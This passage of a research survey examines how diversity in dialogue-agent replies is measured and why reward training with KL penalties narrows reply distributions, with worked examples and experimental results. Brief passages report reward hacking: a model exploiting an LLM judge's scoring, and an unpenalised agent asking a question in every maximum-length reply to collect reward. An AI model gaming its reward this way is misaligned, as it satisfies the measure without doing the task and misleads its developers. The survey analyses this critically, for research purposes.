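The direct method is to label each reply with its purpose and calculate the entropy of the labels. For an agent made of intent experts, a histogram of which expert supplied each sent reply gives much the same information, provided each expert's replies match its intent. For other agents, people or a language model must assign the labels.

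Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested a similar distinction in mathematics, where two correct solutions may use the same approach in different words. Annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions by whether their approaches matched. Light rewording, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, could make the embedding distance between solutions with the same approach larger than the distance between solutions with different approaches. Solutions to a problem also share restated conditions and routine steps, which obscure the parts that differ. A wider set of existing measures usually distinguished one approach from two, but was much less reliable at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

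These results may not fully apply to dialogue, where replies are shorter and share less routine text. They still suggest that embedding distance is a risky substitute for counting intents, especially when an agent has learned to express one favoured intent in different words.

### Tests against human judgement

In the most widely used test, Tevet and Berant compared sets of replies with different content to sets that reworded a single reply. They used 200 sets for each of three tasks, half varied and half reworded. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the type of set. Sentence-BERT is a network that produces sentence embeddings. The result for NLI diversity comes from Stasaski and Hearst, who tested that measure on the dialogue sets.

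| Measure | Dialogue replies | Story endings | Completions of three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Confidence NLI diversity | 0.62 | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Sentence-BERT and NLI diversity both clearly beat distinct-n on dialogue and come close to human raters. The confidence intervals of all three overlap, so their order is uncertain. The raters reach only 0.63, perhaps partly because the labels record what the writers were asked to do and not how well they did it. Someone who tries to write five different replies to a short comment may produce five similar ones.

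Tevet and Berant's McDiv benchmark contains about 6,000 sets made in the same way. A harder subset of 3,000 sets was chosen so that distinct-n has no correlation with the labels. On the dialogue sets in this subset, correlations with the labels were about 0.7 for human ratings and 0.6 for Sentence-BERT, the best automatic measure.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used McDiv to test a measure that doesn't use embeddings. It records how surprising the last reply is to a language model that has read the others. Repetitive replies become easy to predict. On the completion task, the best cut-off score sorted 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the harder subset. Its reworded sets tend to repeat unusually dramatic endings, so a measure based on surprise may react to the drama rather than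 the lack of variety.

Han and colleagues tested Sem-Ent on whole groups of conversations, using eight combinations of model and sampling method. Each of the 28 possible pairs was judged 25 times on replies to ten messages. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.76 with Sem-Ent and 0.67 with n-gram entropy, but eight combinations are too few to make that gap reliable. There is better evidence that Sem-Ent is stable. Changing the number of clusters left its ranking of dialogue methods almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.98, and changing the embedding model gave a correlation of 0.88.

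*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a newer test on sets of research proposals, in which the Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time. The annotators had first checked that every set was coherent and on topic, so the test doesn't show how the score treats incoherent or off-topic sets.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a language model how diverse a set of sentences is. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of sets whose sentences all used the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and asked which set was more diverse. It chose the second set 87.0% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They avoided this bias by having it rate each set separately on a five-point scale and averaging five ratings.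 Over 70 pairs, its preferences then matched those of trained annotators in 80.6% of comparisons on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

They then used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard for testing 12 measures. On sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with the ratings 48.4% of the time, no better than chance, while a Vendi score based on embeddings agreed 80.7% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, and only the smaller human study connects them to people's judgements.

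Lee and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, matched 85.0% of the human labels for mathematical approaches, while pairs of annotators agreed 80% of the time. On the 64 cases where the annotators agreed, the judge differed from them on only two. But when Lee and colleagues used such a judge as a training reward, the model learned to exploit how the judge scored answers without widening its range of approaches. A judge that works well on ordinary text may therefore fail on text from a model trained on its scores.

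Some claims that a judge agrees with human raters are weaker than they sound. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes its judge's scores and human scores as "highly correlated". Both sets favour the same system on most prompts, but their correlation across the 18 prompts listed is only 0.41. The judge appears able to identify the more diverse system, but not the prompts where that system's advantage is largest. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that its judge agreed with the combined human verdict on diversity slightly more often than individual annotators agreed with each other. Combining verdicts removes some individual disagreement, so this result doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

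*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judges, embeddings and n-grams on sets of ten responses. Across 60 combinations of method, model and dataset, correlations between the three types of measure ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. N-gram scores were already near their maximum for sets that the judge scored two or three out of five, while embedding distance kept rising up to the judge's top score. A study that reports only one type of measure could therefore rank training methods differently from a study that reports another.

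### Diversity without quality

Random text scores well on most diversity measures because random sentences have little in common. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had GPT-4-turbo write grammatical sentences that made no sense, diversity based on average embedding similarity rose from 26.8 to 42.0 on their 100-point scale. Shuffling the words of sensible sentences raised the self-BLEU measure from 79.5 to 96.8. Tevet and Berant found that human raters, by contrast, give varied but poor sets low ratings for diversity, so they had raters score quality separately first.

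Bad replies can also help an agent reach a diversity target. Stasaski and Hearst devised a procedure that repeatedly replaces the reply that adds least to diversity with a newly sampled one. For a caller's message about theatre tickets, the procedure raised the NLI diversity of the replies from 4 to 10, but one of the new replies was a refusal to be the caller's wife. Across their experiments, two automatic relevance scores changed by only 0.08% and 1.1% on average, which suggests that these scores are poor at detecting such replies.

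Khoriaty and colleagues tried to include quality in the measure by multiplying surprise by coherence, which is high when a language model rates each reply as plausible on its own. Random noise then scored only 0.05 with Qwen2.5-3B. But scrambled replies of several kinds scored 0.29 and sensible ones 0.19, the reverse of the intended order. A combined score also does not show whether a change came from diversity or quality.

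Diversity and coherence can also be reported separately and plotted against each other. Coherence is an automatic score for how well a reply fits the conversation. Han and colleagues' data provide an example. They trained a dialogue model with less weight on replies from common clusters, and a setting, γ, controlled the size of the reduction.

| Training | Sem-Ent | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.549 | 0.8489 |
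| γ = 1 | 2.623 | 0.8570 |
| γ = 5 | 2.655 | 0.8593 |
| γ = 10 | 2.696 | 0.8583 |
| γ = 30 | 2.782 | 0.8575 |
| γ = 100 | 2.844 | 0.8436 |

A setting is dominated if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Ordinary training and γ = 1 are dominated, since γ = 30 beats them on both diversity and coherence. The remaining settings form the quality-diversity frontier, where a gain on one score means a loss on the other. The coherence scores have a margin of error of about 0.004, so the small differences between γ = 5, 10 and 30 may be noise. The drop in coherence at γ = 100 is larger than that and looks real. The gains in Sem-Ent call for some caution, because the training used the same kind of clusters as the measure.

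To compare two methods, researchers vary a setting such as temperature and plot each method's frontier of diversity against quality. If one frontier lies above the other throughout, that method gives more diversity at every level of quality. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much quality a user is willing to give up for diversity. Comparing the methods at a single temperature can mislead, because one may look more diverse only because it produces worse text.

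The choice of quality score can also bias the result. In one experiment, *Intent Factored Generation* plots semantic entropy against the score of a reward model trained on the same human preferences as the agents. This score shows how much reward the agents give up for variety. It may undervalue good replies that were rare in the preference data, so having independent human raters check the replies would strengthen the comparison.

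## Theory: why maximising one reward narrows the reply distribution

Diversity measures can show that an agent's range of replies has narrowed, but not why. One way to look for the cause is to work out mathematically which policy a training objective favours and whether training would lead to that policy. Most of this section uses one example, in which a user mentions a trip to Paris and the reference model has three possible replies.

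| Reply | Probability in the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment about the city | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Question about museums | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Anecdote about a bakery | 0.2 | 1.0 |

### The best policy without a penalty

The simplest objective is the average reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

where π(y) is the probability of reply y and r(y) is its reward. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, and it equals that member only if all the weight is there. The reference model averages 1.06 in the example. An agent that always asks about museums averages 1.2, and every percentage point of probability it moves to the compliment or the anecdote costs it 0.002.

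Korbak and colleagues call this outcome "distribution collapse". It can happen even when the reward is accurate and exploration is good (see the first section). They cite earlier studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which models trained to maximise a reward became less fluent and less varied.

They also argue that a full distribution is useful even when a model answers a particular request, such as summarising a document, where only the single best output might seem to matter. It shows how uncertain the model is, and the most probable output is often poor and can be improved on by comparing several samples. A simpler reason applies in open conversation, where many replies are about equally good and a user may return to the same subject.

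The argument also covers agents that look ahead, with the expected return in place of the reward.

### The best policy with a KL penalty

With the usual KL penalty, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − b KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model and b is the weight of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

J(π) = −b Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b))]

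The expression under π(y) is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes this:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = b ln Z − b KL(π‖π*)

The term b ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

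The table applies the formula to the Paris replies.

| Penalty weight b | Compliment | Question | Anecdote | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 2.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |

With a heavy penalty, training slightly increases diversity, because the question earns the highest reward but the reference model used it less than the compliment. As the penalty weakens, the model increasingly gives the question instead of the other two replies.

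Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z and shows what controls their relative frequency:

ln [π*(1)/π*(2)] = ln [π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)] + [r(1) − r(2)]/b

The last term explains the collapse, because a fixed difference in reward multiplies the ratio of probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as b shrinks. When two replies have equal rewards, the term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. The compliment is therefore 2.5 times as likely as the anecdote in every row. A good reply that was rare before training stays rare compared with other replies that earn the same reward.

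For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as b approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with all failing replies removed. If only the compliment and the anecdote passed, their probabilities would approach 0.71 and 0.29. This would preserve all the reference model's variety among passing replies.

The same value of b can have very different effects on different models. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to pass, b should be 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The scale of the reward matters too, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving b.

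### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) go further in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical arguments and another to detect them, and they present a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse in the first model. If the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does π*, because an exponential is never zero. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

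The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish diversity. In the last row of the table, the compliment and the anecdote both have non-zero probabilities, yet a sample of 1,000 replies from that policy would have about a 90% chance of containing only the question. Language models give every possible reply a non-zero probability even without a penalty, because of how they compute probabilities, so this property can't distinguish a collapsed model from a varied one. Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that a weak penalty concentrates the policy near the highest rewards.

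In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimal policy under the penalised objective is often narrow. They call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward reply a high probability. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reply whose reward is 0.1 higher than that of an otherwise equal reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

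How far this applies depends on the penalty weight, b, that developers choose. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted b during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Developers now tend to use a small fixed value, and many recipes for training reasoning omit the penalty. One open code base sets b to 0.05, and at that value the same advantage of 0.1 makes a reply only 7.4 times as likely. That would still reduce variety considerably, but it is far from total collapse.

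GX-Chen and colleagues also use "collapse" for cases where equally rewarded replies keep the very unequal probabilities they had under the reference model. In these cases, the objective leaves the range of replies narrow without narrowing it further. This distinction matters when comparing a model before and after training, because inherited narrowness would appear in both.

When two replies differ in both reward and reference probability, one value of b makes them equally likely. For the question and the compliment, that value is 0.2/ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.39. The compliment is more common at higher weights and the question at lower ones. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation where two groups of outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. According to the formula, the preferred group should change at a weight of 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. One value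 of b can make two replies equally likely, but generally not a large number of them.

An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability evenly, makes equally rewarded replies equally likely when used alone, but a reply's probability still grows exponentially with its reward. Juneja and colleagues use both a bonus and a penalty. If the two have equal weight, the 2.5-to-1 ratio between the compliment and the anecdote shrinks to its square root, about 1.6 to 1.

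GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every reply whose reward passes a threshold and replaces the reward with

r(z) + b [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

where z is the acceptable reply that the reference model favours most. The extra term cancels the reference model's preferences. With a threshold of 1.0 and b at 0.1, the compliment keeps its reward of 1.00, the question gets 1.05 and the anecdote gets 1.09. The best policy then uses each a third of the time. The price is that the question's original advantage of 0.2 disappears, so the designer has to decide which differences in quality are small enough to ignore.

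In one experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which it already produced more often before this training. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The evidence from chat is weaker. After training on real user requests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 3.88 functionally different answers with a standard algorithm and 4.14 with MARA, a difference well within the margin of error. A version that measured the KL divergence in the opposite direction reached 4.62. Diversity measured by embeddings was about the same for all three and lower than before training.

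The experiment with 1s and 2s is also hard to explain from the best policy alone. With equal rewards, the trained model should have kept the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process must have made it more extreme.

### How the likelier of two equal replies pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They consider a softmax policy, which has an adjustable score z for each reply and converts the scores to probabilities:

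p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Training by gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Differentiating the average reward gives the speed of that change:

dz(i)/dt = p(i) a(i)

Here a(i) is the reply's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The probability p(i) appears because an agent learns from the replies it sends, so common replies get more updates. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores, and so

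d/dt ln [p(i)/p(j)] = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

If two replies have the same reward, they also have the same advantage, a, and the right-hand side becomes a[p(i) − p(j)]. While worse replies remain, a is positive, and the likelier of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a question and an anecdote each receive a reward of 1 and an insult receives 0. Their starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Solving the equations shows how these probabilities change as training removes the insult.

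| Insult | Question | Anecdote | Question-to-anecdote ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 78.1% | 20.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 90.4% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 |

Most of the anecdote's probability goes to the question, although the two earn the same reward. With equal rewards, this shift slows down because the advantage shrinks along with the insult's probability. Each tenfold drop in insults takes about ten times as long as the one before, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the speed when they describe an exponential runaway that makes collapse inevitable. If the insult disappeared, the ratio of questions to anecdotes would stop changing. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with a policy that favours the question but still uses both replies.

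The equation also describes training without a KL penalty. A penalty counteracts gains over the reference model, most strongly for the reply that has gained most. With it, enough training would restore the original ratio in this simple setting. The mechanism matters most when the penalty is absent or weak, or when training ends before the ratio has recovered.

Random sampling can narrow a policy even after all the bad replies are gone. Suppose two good replies each have a probability of 0.5, and training raises the score of whichever one the agent sends. Neither gains on average, but any single update leaves them unequal. With a step size of 1, the sampled reply's probability rises to 0.73 and the effective number of replies falls from 2.00 to 1.79. A later draw may reverse this, but Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model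 Planning* that the expected distance from an even distribution never decreases.

Wang and colleagues observed this narrowing in a very small language model that learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. They drew 100 samples for each pair of endpoints and counted the different correct routes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there, but the number of routes continued to fall until only one was left. With the penalty, the model kept more routes but lost some accuracy.

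The proof assumes that every correct answer produces an update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, instead samples several replies to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, the group produces no update, so GRPO avoids this form of drift once every reply is correct.

Agents that choose replies by their Q-values may also avoid this narrowing. In principle, a Q-value estimates how well a reply works, regardless of how often the agent sends it. Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded individual steps, Q-learning assigned all the valid next steps the same value and kept the routes diverse. When they rewarded only complete routes, Q-learning failed to learn the task. The agent would also need to choose at random among replies with similar values, because always sending the top-scoring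 one would narrow its replies again.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. An outcome that occurs half as often then gets twice the reward when it does occur. The division cancels the factor p(i) in the original equation, leaving

dz(i)/dt = r(i) − p(i) Σ r(k)

The scores stop changing when p(i) = r(i)/Σ r(k), so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The original Paris rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 would give probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, for an effective number of 2.99. The question would still be the most likely outcome, but only 1.2 times as likely as each of the others.

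A test of the method used a game where an agent moves through a grid and receives a reward for where it stops. The two-dimensional game had four equally good regions. GRPO settled on one of them even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version of GRPO used all four. Scaling reduced the distance from the intended distribution by about 89% in two dimensions, but by only 29% in four.

The method has two drawbacks for conversation. First, poor replies keep some probability if they earn any reward. If ten good replies earn 1.0 each and 1,000 poor ones earn 0.1 each, the poor ones end up with 91% of the probability. Second, the algorithm has to estimate how common each outcome is by counting repeats within a small group of samples, and conversational replies seldom match word for word. If all the replies in a group are different, each gets the same estimated probability, and scaling multiplies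 every reward by the same number. To have any effect on dialogue, the method would need to count replies of the same kind, such as those with the same intent.

### When a model cannot represent the best policy

The formula for π* assumes the model can produce any distribution over replies. Dymetman argues that real language models can't, and that this limitation makes collapse more likely. A model can easily learn to repeat one acceptable reply, because it only has to make each next word likely. To produce all the acceptable replies in the right proportions, it has to coordinate the probabilities at every point where the replies diverge.

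If π* is out of reach, training favours whichever available policy has the best objective. For pass-or-fail rewards, the difference between policies A and B is

J(A) − J(B) = (pass rate of A − pass rate of B) − b [KL(A‖π_ref) − KL(B‖π_ref)]

When b is small, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last digits match. About 35% of the reference model's sequences pass. The model being trained receives only the previous digit as input, so it has no record of the first digit when it chooses the last. The table gives the effective number of sequences, calculated from Dymetman's reported entropies.

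| Penalty weight b | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |

The reference model with its failures removed has an effective number of about 7.4. The trained model falls far short of that combination of variety and accuracy. It learns to copy the previous digit, which guarantees a match. With a weaker penalty, it converges to a single sequence.

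Dymetman points out that the same limited model could come much closer to the ideal distribution with a different objective. But one of the two alternatives he gives passes only 39% of the time, so many of its varied answers are wrong. When he removed the model's limitation, training with a weak penalty still led to collapse, which shows that the learning process can cause the problem even without that limitation.

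This example also helps with a dispute about the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to the "mode-seeking" tendency of the direction reinforcement learning normally uses. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency appears when a model is too limited to match its target. A sufficiently flexible model would reproduce the target, including any variety in it. Nobody has measured how limited large dialogue models are in this respect. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

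### How human raters tilt the reward

In RLHF, rewards come from human judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour typical text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

Their model of the reward is

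r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the reply's actual usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for typicality, because the model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/b) exp(r_true(y)/b)

If several replies are equally useful, the exponential is the same for each, but an exponent above 1 enlarges the differences between their probabilities under the reference model. This is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. If the three Paris replies were equally useful, they would keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without bias. With α equal to b, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With α at four times b, they become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the effective number falls to 1.36.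 Typicality bias can therefore narrow a distribution over replies that an unbiased reward would leave unchanged.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, then tested whether the more typical reply got a higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each ±0.07.

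These figures are good evidence that raters preferred typical text, but it is less clear that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The data support the direction of the effect but not its size in a given agent, because the estimates can't be put directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The helpfulness ratings are also on a different scale from a trained reward model's scores.

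Typicality bias also applies only where people's preferences shape the reward, so it does not affect a reward based on automatically checking a mathematical answer. The agent with intent experts learned from the mood of a simulated user, so the bias would affect it only if that user responded more warmly to familiar remarks.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, and a request for a set with probabilities with a typical range of jokes. When they asked models directly to name a US state, a few answers such as California and Texas kept recurring. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave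 for all 50 states were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding-based diversity of direct requests. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One output per request | List of outputs | List with probabilities |
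|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Users can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, and lowering it increased diversity. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking for a list reduced the quality of individual outputs somewhat, especially in smaller models.

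They also tried the method in conversation, using records of one person trying to persuade another to donate to a charity. A language model played the person being asked. At each turn it proposed several replies, and the program picked one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities in some runs. Compared with direct requests, the method produced simulated donations closer to the real ones and replies more varied in wording and meaning, though the replies were still harder to read than what people had written.

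These results suggest that trained models can often still produce replies they rarely give. They are weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the same prompt could bring back replies that had become rare for another reason. Zhang and colleagues also compared models after successive stages of training, which is more direct evidence about the cause and belongs with the later comparisons of training stages.

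### What the theory assumes and leaves open

The formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion with a fixed reward, but most real training stops earlier. The equations for learning dynamics describe the path to that endpoint, but they give each reply its own adjustable score. In a language model, replies share parameters, so training on one reply also changes the probabilities of others. These equations can't predict how much diversity a particular agent will lose after a given amount of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account gives little guidance on which settings to choose. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

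The theory also describes only the replies to a single conversation. It does not imply that an agent will send "I don't know" to everyone, unless that reply earns the highest reward each time. It also does not imply that separately trained models will agree, except where they have similar rewards or reference models.

Measured diversity also depends on what counts as one reply. In the mathematics, each wording is a separate reply, but the reward may depend mainly on intent. Suppose the reference model has twenty equally common replies, ten complimenting Paris and ten asking about museums. If every compliment earns 1.0 and every question earns 1.2, a penalty weight of 0.02 nearly eliminates the compliments. The ten questions stay equally common because their rewards are equal. The effective number of wordings falls from 20 to 10, while the effective number of intents falls from 2 to 1. A researcher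 who counted only words and phrases could easily underestimate how much the agent had narrowed.

The claim that low diversity comes from having a "single objective" also needs qualifying. A reward that adds up scores for politeness, accuracy and warmth is still a single number, and one reply will usually have the highest total. Adding more criteria changes which reply scores highest but doesn't reward variety. To reward variety, the objective has to depend on how the agent spreads its probability across replies, as it does with an entropy bonus, or on the whole set of replies, as in some later experiments.

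Choosing an intent before the wording doesn't stop the reply distribution from narrowing, because the dialogue manager's choice of intent is also a policy, and the same argument applies to it. With an entropy bonus of weight b, the dialogue manager's best policy is softmax sampling with the Q-values divided by b. Separating intent from wording lets designers apply the bonus directly to intents, so the agent can't increase the bonus by rewording the same compliment.

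## Experiments on dialogue agents trained against a reward

The theory doesn't predict how much variety a real agent loses. Researchers have trained neural dialogue agents by reinforcement learning since the mid-2010s, but most measured how well the agents did a task and mentioned repetition only in passing.

### A reward that penalises repetition

In an early project, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to keep agents from getting stuck in repetitive replies. In one of their examples, two agents trained by an earlier method say "See you later" to each other four times in a row.

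They had two copies of a new agent talk to each other, and rewarded each reply with a weighted sum:

reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × novelty + 0.5 × coherence

Ease of answering was high when a dull response, such as "I have no idea", was unlikely to follow. Novelty was the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the agent's reply and its previous one, so a similarity of 0.9 gave a score of 0.11 and a similarity of 0.5 gave 0.69. Coherence was based on the mutual information score from the 2015 study of dull replies by some of the same researchers. Training started from a model that already used this score, because the researchers thought an ordinary imitation model would produce too little variety for reinforcement learning.

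| Model | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Turns before a dull or repeated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 2.68 |
| Mutual information | 0.011 | 0.031 | 3.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.017 | 0.041 | 4.48 |

Training against a reward therefore increased lexical diversity, as expected, since the reward included a novelty term. The paper reports no agent trained without that term, so the effect of the other terms is unknown. The last column also nearly measures the reward itself, because a conversation ended when an agent gave a listed dull reply or repeated more than 80% of the words in its previous one. Human judgments are more independent evidence. Judges preferred the new agent's conversations 72% of the time and the mutual information model's 12% of the time. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%.

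The diversity scores come from one reply to each test message, so they don't show how much the replies to a single message vary. The novelty term compared only consecutive replies, so the agents could still get into longer loops. In one printed conversation, the agents keep asking each other's name and age, and both always answer that they are Daniel, aged twelve. The trained agent also tended to end its replies with a question, a pattern that distinct-n may not detect.

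### Negotiators that drift from human language

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each negotiator has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. They then practised against another agent, with the points they won as the reward.

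When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents during practice, the messages diverged from human language, a problem known as language drift. The reward did not require the agents to write as people do. The researchers therefore stopped updating the practice partner and added one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The agents in their published results were trained on both imitation and the value of the deal.

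Even with these precautions, perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, so the agent predicted them slightly less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse language. The increase is also weak evidence about diversity, since an agent could move away from human language and still use a wide range of messages.

The paper doesn't directly describe a loss of variety, but it notes that agents trained or steered by the reward often rephrased the same demand at every turn. Repetition within a conversation doesn't prove mode collapse, but it shows how an agent can vary its words while keeping the same intent. Some of the narrowness existed before the reward was introduced, since 76% of the imitation agent's messages in practice negotiations were copies of messages in its training data.

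Lewis and colleagues did not measure the diversity of their reward-trained agents' replies. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) later added a diversity score to the same task to distinguish agents that discovered new strategies from those that repeated dull replies to compromise.

### Different rewards and a KL penalty

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) had people rate reply diversity. They collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, then used these to train new agents offline. The reward combined seven signals. Some came from the user's response, such as positive sentiment, long messages and laughter (detected by counting "ha"). Another rewarded the agent for asking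 questions.

Crowd workers talked to each agent for at least three turns and rated it on a seven-point scale.

| Training method | Diversity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 2.20 ± 0.41 | 2.36 ± 0.42 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 3.42 ± 0.54 | 3.24 ± 0.47 |
| Ψ-learning with a KL penalty | 2.82 ± 0.50 | 3.73 ± 0.53 |
| Top-scoring word among samples from the original model | 3.13 ± 0.58 | 1.87 ± 0.34 |

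Ψ-learning is a version of Q-learning that uses a softened maximum over possible next words, so it is less likely to overrate them. The fluency column matters because a method can get a fairly high diversity rating by producing nearly random text, as the one in the last row did.

Without the KL penalty, the agent learned to ask a question in every reply and to use the maximum length of 30 tokens. This is reward hacking, since the agent earned reward for question words and question marks whether or not the question made sense. Its replies were also obviously repetitive. In a printed conversation, two of its three replies begin "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The KL penalty made replies more fluent and more varied. This fits the theory that a penalty keeps a policy closer to the reference model, although the penalised agents still shifted towards cheerful, polite remarks.

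The experiment does not show whether the penalised agents gave less varied replies than the model they started from, because the paper gives no diversity rating for that model. The ratings also measure variety within a conversation, not among possible replies to one message.

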